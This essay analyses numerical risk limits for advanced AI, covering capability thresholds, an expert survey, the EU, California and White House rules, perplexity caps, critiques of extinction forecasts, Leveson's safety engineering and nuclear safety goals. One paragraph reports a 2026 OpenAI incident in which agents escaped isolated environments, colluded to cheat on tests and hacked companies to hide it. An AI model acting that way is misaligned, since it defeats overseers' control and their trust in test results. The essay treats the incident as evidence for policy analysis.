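A risk limit that only informs decisions can still have consequences. If a model's estimated risk exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Or it might have to run further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Koessler and colleagues want to keep this direct check alongside the capability thresholds, in case one is set in the wrong place or goes out of date.

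However, the proposal gives companies a lot of freedom. A company that finds one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its limit may keep the threshold if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. Only the first exception follows from the argument about unreliable estimates. The second counts the benefits twice, since Koessler and colleagues also want regulators to consider benefits when they choose the limit. It also lets a company set the limit aside whenever a model is valuable enough, so the limit would hardly constrain the company.

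Koessler and colleagues present the arrangement as temporary and say risk limits should play a more direct role as estimates improve. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms to improve the estimates faster, but they don't specify how accurate the estimates would have to become.

### What experts think of the idea

Many experts share this reluctance to base decisions on a number alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked people from research, government, business and civil society about 98 statements in September and October 2024. The survey was a joint project of the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and researchers at Oxford. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated each statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

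| Statement, in this report's terms | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk limit, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk limits should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
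| Risk limits should be used to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A system that exceeds a risk limit may not be deployed, as a strict rule | 0.00 |

The respondents clearly wanted risk limits to inform decisions but had no collective view on using them as a strict rule. The average of zero could mean that most people were indifferent or that support and opposition were evenly balanced. Schuett and colleagues attribute this result mainly to how unreliable current risk estimates are.

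The results give less support to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. Respondents only mildly favoured that and were much keener on letting the limits inform deployment decisions directly. Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk limits, with an average of −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

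Respondents also had doubts about the simpler tests. They agreed that a lack of reliable methods makes risk limits hard to apply (1.23), and almost as strongly that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply (1.21). They also thought it unclear which safeguards are adequate for which abilities (1.13). These ratings suggest that replacing a risk limit with a capability threshold leaves a good deal of uncertainty, though they don't show which problem is worse.

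The respondents favoured a structure similar to British practice, with an upper limit, a lower limit (0.91) and an ALARP zone between the two (0.90). They strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include both (1.08).

The survey isn't an independent test of the proposal, because its lead author, Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues. Its questions also covered how thresholds should work but not whether they are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. A parallel public consultation drew 45 participants, one of whom objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

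### What current rules contain

Lawmakers and companies have mostly adopted the simpler rules without the risk limit that is supposed to guide them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commitments allowed companies to define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of deployment. A company could therefore keep its promise without estimating a probability.

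The EU's rules refer to the probability of harm but don't set a numerical limit on it. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires both the risk from each hazard and the total risk to be "acceptable". For the most advanced general-purpose models, Article 56 calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The Code of Practice for these models lets the companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

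California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to make few and vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

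The newest agreement is voluntary. President Trump and six AI companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

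| Rule or commitment | Numbers in it | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No risk limit | Each company |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | No risk limit | The provider, in the first instance |
| EU Code of Practice | No risk limit | Each company that signs |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ training operations; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage (all set by legislators) | Each developer, in its own framework |
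| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No risk limit | Each developer, since legislators removed the ban on "unreasonable" risk |
| White House accord (2026) | No risk limit among the reported terms | The companies |

All six leave the acceptable likelihood of a catastrophe to the companies, which is the arrangement that survey respondents rejected most strongly.

### What companies have committed to

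The companies' own frameworks don't fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition, numerical or verbal, that an outsider could check. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any single company appearing reckless.

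Companies could improve by copying each other, but only up to a point. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development. This fits Koessler and colleagues' view that companies aren't ready to rely on risk estimates.

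The scores partly reflect SaferAI's criteria, which call for an explicit maximum risk, so a company that considers capability thresholds sufficient loses points. They also measure what a company has written down, which may be more or less than what it does. But a preference for numbers doesn't fully explain the low marks for risk tolerance, because Stelling and colleagues would also have accepted a measurable condition stated in words.

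### Perplexity as a proxy

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a new measure for limiting AI. Language models first learn to predict text, in a phase of training called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a text has n tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigned probability pᵢ to the token that came in position i. The log-perplexity is −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, the average of the negative logarithms. A lower score means better predictions.

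Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published some of OpenAI's own scores, which overfeed.news lists in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The right-hand column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms and are calculated per token.

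| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that the field would agree on common limits. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary on it, Downes (2026) quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

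The scheme resembles a capability threshold because a measurement triggers a duty to show safeguards. It is also practical because perplexity is a single number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on.

But perplexity measures only pretraining, so Mowshowitz thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters. Companies also improve their models afterwards, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. A limit on perplexity would give them a reason to put more effort into this later training.

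Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A cap just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this also held for the leading companies under a cap, an advance that now takes one year would take about two. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, and he isn't sure the result carries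 over. Either way, a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year, and the risk could rise with them.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text the testers choose, so two equally capable models can get different scores. Mowshowitz thinks this matters less at first, because the most useful comparison is between successive models from the same company.

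The biggest problem for a regulator is that nobody knows how much risk goes with a given score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. In the bioweapon example, one can roughly calculate how much danger a 30 per cent success rate adds, but nobody can do that for a log-perplexity of 0.70.

### Does a proxy hide the risk?

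Every threshold allows some risk, whether or not anybody has calculated it. Stelling and colleagues object that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise. In the bioweapon example, a 30 per cent threshold allows an added yearly risk of one in 10,000 if five groups are trying to build a weapon, but one in 1,000 if fifty are. A company that publishes only the 30 per cent threshold hasn't revealed which of these risks it accepts.

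A stated limit also shows when a company lowers its standards. Suppose the company raises the threshold from 30 to 50 per cent. If the number of groups has halved, the added risk is still one in 10,000; otherwise, the company has doubled the risk it accepts. Without the limit and the assumptions behind it, nobody outside the company can tell which has happened. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks in which companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

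Koessler and colleagues can reply that their proposal already meets this objection, because companies would have to set the risk limit before choosing a threshold. The objection applies to current practice, in which companies skip that step. A defender of current practice might answer that a bad estimate can also hide risk. If a company reports a risk of one in 10,000 when the true risk is one in 100, the public is worse informed than if the company had reported nothing.

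That is a good reason not to treat the estimate as decisive, but it doesn't justify leaving the estimate out. A company that publishes its limit and its reasoning gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, a government with better intelligence could see that the company assumed five groups and tell it that there are fifty. If the company published only a threshold, the threshold would still rest on that mistake, but nobody could find it. No one can yet do the calculation for a perplexity cap, so a regulator that adopted one would be choosing how fast AI may advance without knowing how much risk it was accepting.

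## The case against probability limits

Anyone who uses a risk limit has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. Some safety engineers distrust accident probabilities more generally, even for helicopters and ships.

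### Where a probability can come from

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20 per cent, but it would still be good enough to price a policy. People have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

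A theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has seen, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. But the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no comparable theory of either.

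A reader of the essay also pointed out that the asteroid estimate gives the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such do-nothing baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the normal course of making a good product. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities only because they expect different amounts of safety work.

### What forecasters said in 2022

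Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from what they consider the best exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and expert forecasters, known as superforecasters, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

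| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Expert forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% | about 1 in 20,000 |

The last column shows the median spread evenly over 78 years. The high end of the AI experts' range is at least 100 times the low end of the forecasters' range. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations were mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

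Some newer estimates, such as Hubinger's and Turner's, are higher, but both chose to speak publicly, so their estimates don't show that experts as a group have become more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the tournament has a similar bias, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

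Even the expert forecasters' median estimate is about 5,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the estimates are still guesses, even with a hundred of them, and that a bias shared by all the participants would inflate them all.

### Can a track record show who is right?

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a prediction but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify this trust for rare events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for overstating small risks.

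In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G each predict a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

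F is the better forecaster, but F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there their scores differ little. If G's minimum, ε, is 0.01, F's average advantage is about ε²/4 per forecast, or 0.000025. Luck moves an individual score by about 0.3, more than 10,000 times as much. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so showing that F is better takes more than 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

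These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, chance would affect both scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A tester who looked only at the events to which G gave 1 per cent would need even fewer. If G were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 such events happened. If each event's true probability were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. A tester can therefore detect a forecaster who badly overstates rare risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor call this "simply empirically undetectable". But the test requires a few hundred rare events similar to the one in question, and no events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.

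They also think that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who is unsure therefore expects the best score from reporting the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, which can be far above the middle one. A forecaster who considers 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.001 per cent equally plausible would report about 3.4 per cent. Reporting the average isn't obviously a mistake, though, since a regulator needs it to calculate the expected number of deaths.

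### Why a guess can't justify a law

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of extinction forecasts in public policy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops developers from publishing their models, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from the models, and it can't give one if its estimate of the risk came from somebody's intuition. They accept other uses of forecasts. They think companies may find them useful, and they would like more forecasts of AI's economic effects.

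Cost-benefit analysis makes the weakness of probability estimates a worse problem. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing billions of lives could justify stopping AI development, so one weakly supported number would decide the whole question. People also interpret such numbers very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have required a probability about a thousand times lower to call themselves optimists.

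### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while remaining under human control. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks and to strengthen society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

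In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they list three features that make a government measure harder to justify:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal democratic process.

If a legislature passes it, Russell's compliance test has the first feature but not the third. Whether it has the second depends on the danger. The developer is only indirectly responsible if a terrorist misuses a model, but is the obvious party to hold responsible if a model escapes the developer's control, so the objection is much weaker in the case of escape.

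Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen defences. Their recommendations against cyberattacks include using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people to report them. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so governments can justify them without an AI risk estimate.

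Their precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed humans for years and anyone can download it, but it has become mainly a tool for defenders. They admit that the early internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites, is a much less reassuring precedent. They also admit that the American government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires.

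Resilience is also an odd answer to extinction, because humanity could not recover from it. Defences would have to stop every attempt before it got that far. They also take time to build, which is the AI Futures Project's main objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and soon after to become capable of things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

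### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers usually calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of components. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, objects in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024) that this method misses new causes of accidents introduced by software and autonomy. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. As a sensible precaution, its software prevented the pilots from using the engines to brake while the plane was in the air. The plane was skimming over water on the runway, so the software treated it as still airborne. The braking came too late, and the plane ran off the runway even though the software had followed its rules.

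Decisions that are each sensible on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the example of a pilot who abandons a landing because of a hazard on the runway. That is the right decision for the pilot, but at busy airports it has brought planes dangerously close to others taking off from a crossing runway. Only someone planning traffic for the whole airport can prevent this.

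Even when components do fail, a calculation can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose that a plant has three safeguards and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that a single design error disables all three, the true risk is about 100,000 times higher. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, says that assessors usually assume independence and often also assume that the crew will respond correctly.

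Her team compared its own analysis of the Black Hawk helicopter with the official one, which rated several losses of information and communication as relatively unlikely. The official assessment left out the combination of circumstances behind a 1994 accident, when American fighter pilots shot down two Black Hawks after communication broke down between the crews and the air controllers. In another case, a navy relied on the official assessment to put a new vessel into service and ignored the team's analysis. Within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine, much as one of the team's scenarios had described.

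Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and her team both chose the cases and invented the rival method. The cases show that official assessments can miss important dangers, but not how often. Leveson also says that the few scientific tests of probabilistic risk assessment all produced poor results. That method estimates the chance of an accident from the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

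In Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses they want to prevent. They identify the dangerous states that could lead to those losses and the actions by people or software that could cause those states, then design controls against each cause. The method doesn't produce a probability. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) explains that to calculate one, analysts would have to leave out important causes that aren't random or for which they have no data.

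Leveson suggests replacing likelihood with a ranking of how strong the controls are. The strongest controls eliminate the cause, the next strongest make it less common, the next detect it and limit the damage, and the weakest rely on training and procedures. For an AI agent, cutting off internet access would rank above monitoring its traffic, which would rank above telling staff to be careful. An inspector could check such a ranking without estimating any probabilities, but couldn't use it to tell whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in 100 million.

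An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why interactions between AI agents matter. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reports that agents found a way to communicate with one another and break out of their isolated environments. Hundreds of them then cheated together on tests and hacked several companies to hide what they had done. Testing each agent alone could have missed this behavior.

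Researchers have started to apply Leveson's approach to such cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to help risk managers trace how people could lose control of systems that include AI. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the approach transfers to AI, since an AI system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a written procedure. It also warns that people may assume a system is safe because it has passed a detailed analysis.

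### Critics who want better numbers

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and dropped the standards that went with them. Khlaaf and West do want numerical limits, however.

Advocates of probability limits take as their model Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found probabilistic risk analysis. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Engineers still use numerical standards for safety equipment. At the lowest of the four standard levels, a system may fail up to one time in ten when needed,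 and at the highest, at most one time in 10,000. AI companies, by contrast, promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term.

Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, but one of their arguments is also a serious problem for Russell. They say a system's safety can be assessed only for a particular use, not in general. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for a generic vehicle. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to add up the risk from every use anyone might find for it.

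Khlaaf also doubts that the companies are good at predicting danger. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, she disputes the claim in their Pentagon contracts that they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft".

Akhil Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from nuclear power in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026). He describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because a disaster at one could ruin the reputation of all. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies should regulate themselves first, as the nuclear industry did. They could do so without agreeing on a probability. However, concern for reputation mainly gives companies a reason to prevent repeats of accidents the public has already seen, and there may be no such accident before one that causes extinction.

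### The defence of forecasts

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject probabilities still make predictions, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk", and a defender could ask what range they mean. When forecasters give numbers, readers can see how far apart they are and who has changed their mind.

Forecasts can also be useful without a close precedent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators were still confident that it would not happen. But this example supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasting extinction, because there have been many wars and everyone knew within weeks whether the forecast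 was right.

The evidence on AI has also improved since 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about extinction. The OpenAI incident is at least relevant evidence, since it shows that AI agents can evade their developers' control and hide what they are doing. It doesn't show how often such an incident would end in extinction, so forecasters still have to guess.

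### Who has to prove what

Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is unknown. Russell concludes from this that regulators should refuse permission, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments have no right to restrict AI. Both conclusions require further assumptions.

Russell has to assume that waiting does less damage than a wrong approval. That is plausible if people can build the same AI safely later, but people whom an AI-designed drug would have cured can't wait forever. He also has to assume that refusal lowers the risk, which it may not do if a less careful developer abroad builds the system instead. And he assumes that if a company can't show that its product is safe, the uncertainty should count against the company.

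Russell's burden on developers may also be impossible to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that a risk estimate must include the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is a thousand times Russell's limit, however good the original calculation was. Russell accepts that some products may never pass, but a critic can object that this rule no longer separates safe AI from dangerous AI.

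Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that AI developers should be free to proceed by default. They invoke the liberal principle that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, so they leave aside the reasons why forecasters may have underestimated the risk. But releasing a dangerous system also affects people who never agreed to it, and a reasonable person can reject the developer's belief that it is safe. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether to restrict developers until someone decides whose freedom counts. Narayanan and Kapoor also have to assume that a warning will come early enough for governments to change course.

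They go further and say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also thought that policies should be helpful whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Resilience would clearly be helpful if the risk is negligible, but it is much less clear that it would be if the risk is high.

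As a rough calculation, suppose that restricting AI costs the world £1 trillion a year and removes the whole risk of extinction. At the old British figure of £1.65 million per death avoided, the restriction is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above about one in 13,000. It would therefore be justified at the AI experts' median estimate of one in 2,600, but not at the expert forecasters' median of one in 20,000. Russell's limit would require the restriction at either estimate only because the limit is so strict and ignores the cost. A regulator who weighs the cost has to decide which group to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no track record can settle that.

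### Smaller and more frequent harms

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to harms that happen often, such as AI-assisted fraud or agents breaking into computer systems. Regulators can count these incidents. If incidents are independent and 100 occur in a year, the underlying rate is probably within about 20 per cent of that number, which is as accurate as the insurers' estimates for drivers. Forecasters can build a track record within months. The possible losses are also limited, so a very unlikely outcome can't outweigh all the others. A government can justify a restriction by pointing to the victims.

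Leveson's criticism still applies, because a count of last year's incidents may be of little use in predicting next year's if companies have released new models and customers use them in new ways. Khlaaf and West's demand for a defined use is much easier to meet here, because a regulator can set a limit for, say, an AI system that approves bank payments. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to burdening companies for their customers' crimes is as strong as before.

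Disasters such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid for weeks, fall between these harms and extinction. They are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably, but they have some precedents, and experts can separately study some of the steps that lead to them.

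## What numerical limits have done in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators have dealt for decades with meltdowns and crashes caused by control failures. These disasters are rare, but engineers can study the steps that lead to them. Russell cites both industries to support a compliance test, while Leveson takes many of her counterexamples from aviation. In practice, American nuclear regulators have mostly used risk limits to check their own rules, and aviation regulators don't apply their one-in-a-billion limit to software.

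### The first estimate of a meltdown

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators imagined severe reactor accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required the plant to cope. They didn't estimate the probability of an accident. They also wanted several layers of protection, so that one failure alone would not cause a disaster, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. Until then, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of such reactors, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study was also the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such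 as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the broken pumps, power cuts and human errors that could combine to cause it.

Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and, according to the fault tree, emergency cooling fails one time in 100. This sequence then melts the core once in 100,000 years. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, did such calculations for many sequences at two plants and added up the results. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the study's summary, 100 reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more, about the same as meteorites.

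In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also found that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

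Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, so at the study's estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one so early was about 2.5 per cent. The study's total was questionable, but it had correctly warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes could be more dangerous than the huge pipe break regulators had concentrated on. Both happened at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling.

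### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Severe accidents have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the rate Rasmussen's team estimated. Including partial melting in some early reactors would raise the count.

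If the true rate were one in 20,000, the expected number of destroyed cores would be one, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4 per cent. This calculation assumes that cores fail independently, but a single tsunami disabled all three at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives three accidents where one would be expected, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent.

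The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, though it is hard to say by how much. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one meltdown in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000.

Russell's argument starts from a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year. The observed worldwide rate is about 2,500 times higher. Designers of some newer reactors calculate risks close to Russell's figure, but checking those calculations against experience would take tens of millions of reactor-years.

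### What the American safety goals are for

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee urged it to consider setting numerical safety goals. The NRC tried out a draft in 1983 and adopted the final version in 1986. The goals themselves are in words: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and nuclear power should be comparable in safety to other ways of generating electricity, or safer. The NRC uses two numerical health objectives to judge whether plants achieve these goals:

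- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives therefore come to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for prompt deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer.

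To calculate a neighbour's risk directly, engineers would have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactivity before the neighbours can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000. A plant that meets the second limit also meets the objective for prompt deaths if such a release would give an average neighbour less than a 5 per cent chance of prompt death, because 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. A plant that meets the first limit also meets the cancer objective if core damage would give an average neighbour less than a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer.

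The NRC found it hard to choose such substitutes. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993. They concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC allowed them to stop.

The NRC did not make any of these numbers a condition for a licence. In 1990 it ruled that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements" because risk estimates were still too uncertain. A plant gets its licence by complying with engineering rules, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether the plants that comply are safe enough as a group. The core damage figure is a benchmark, although Wasil and colleagues called it a requirement.

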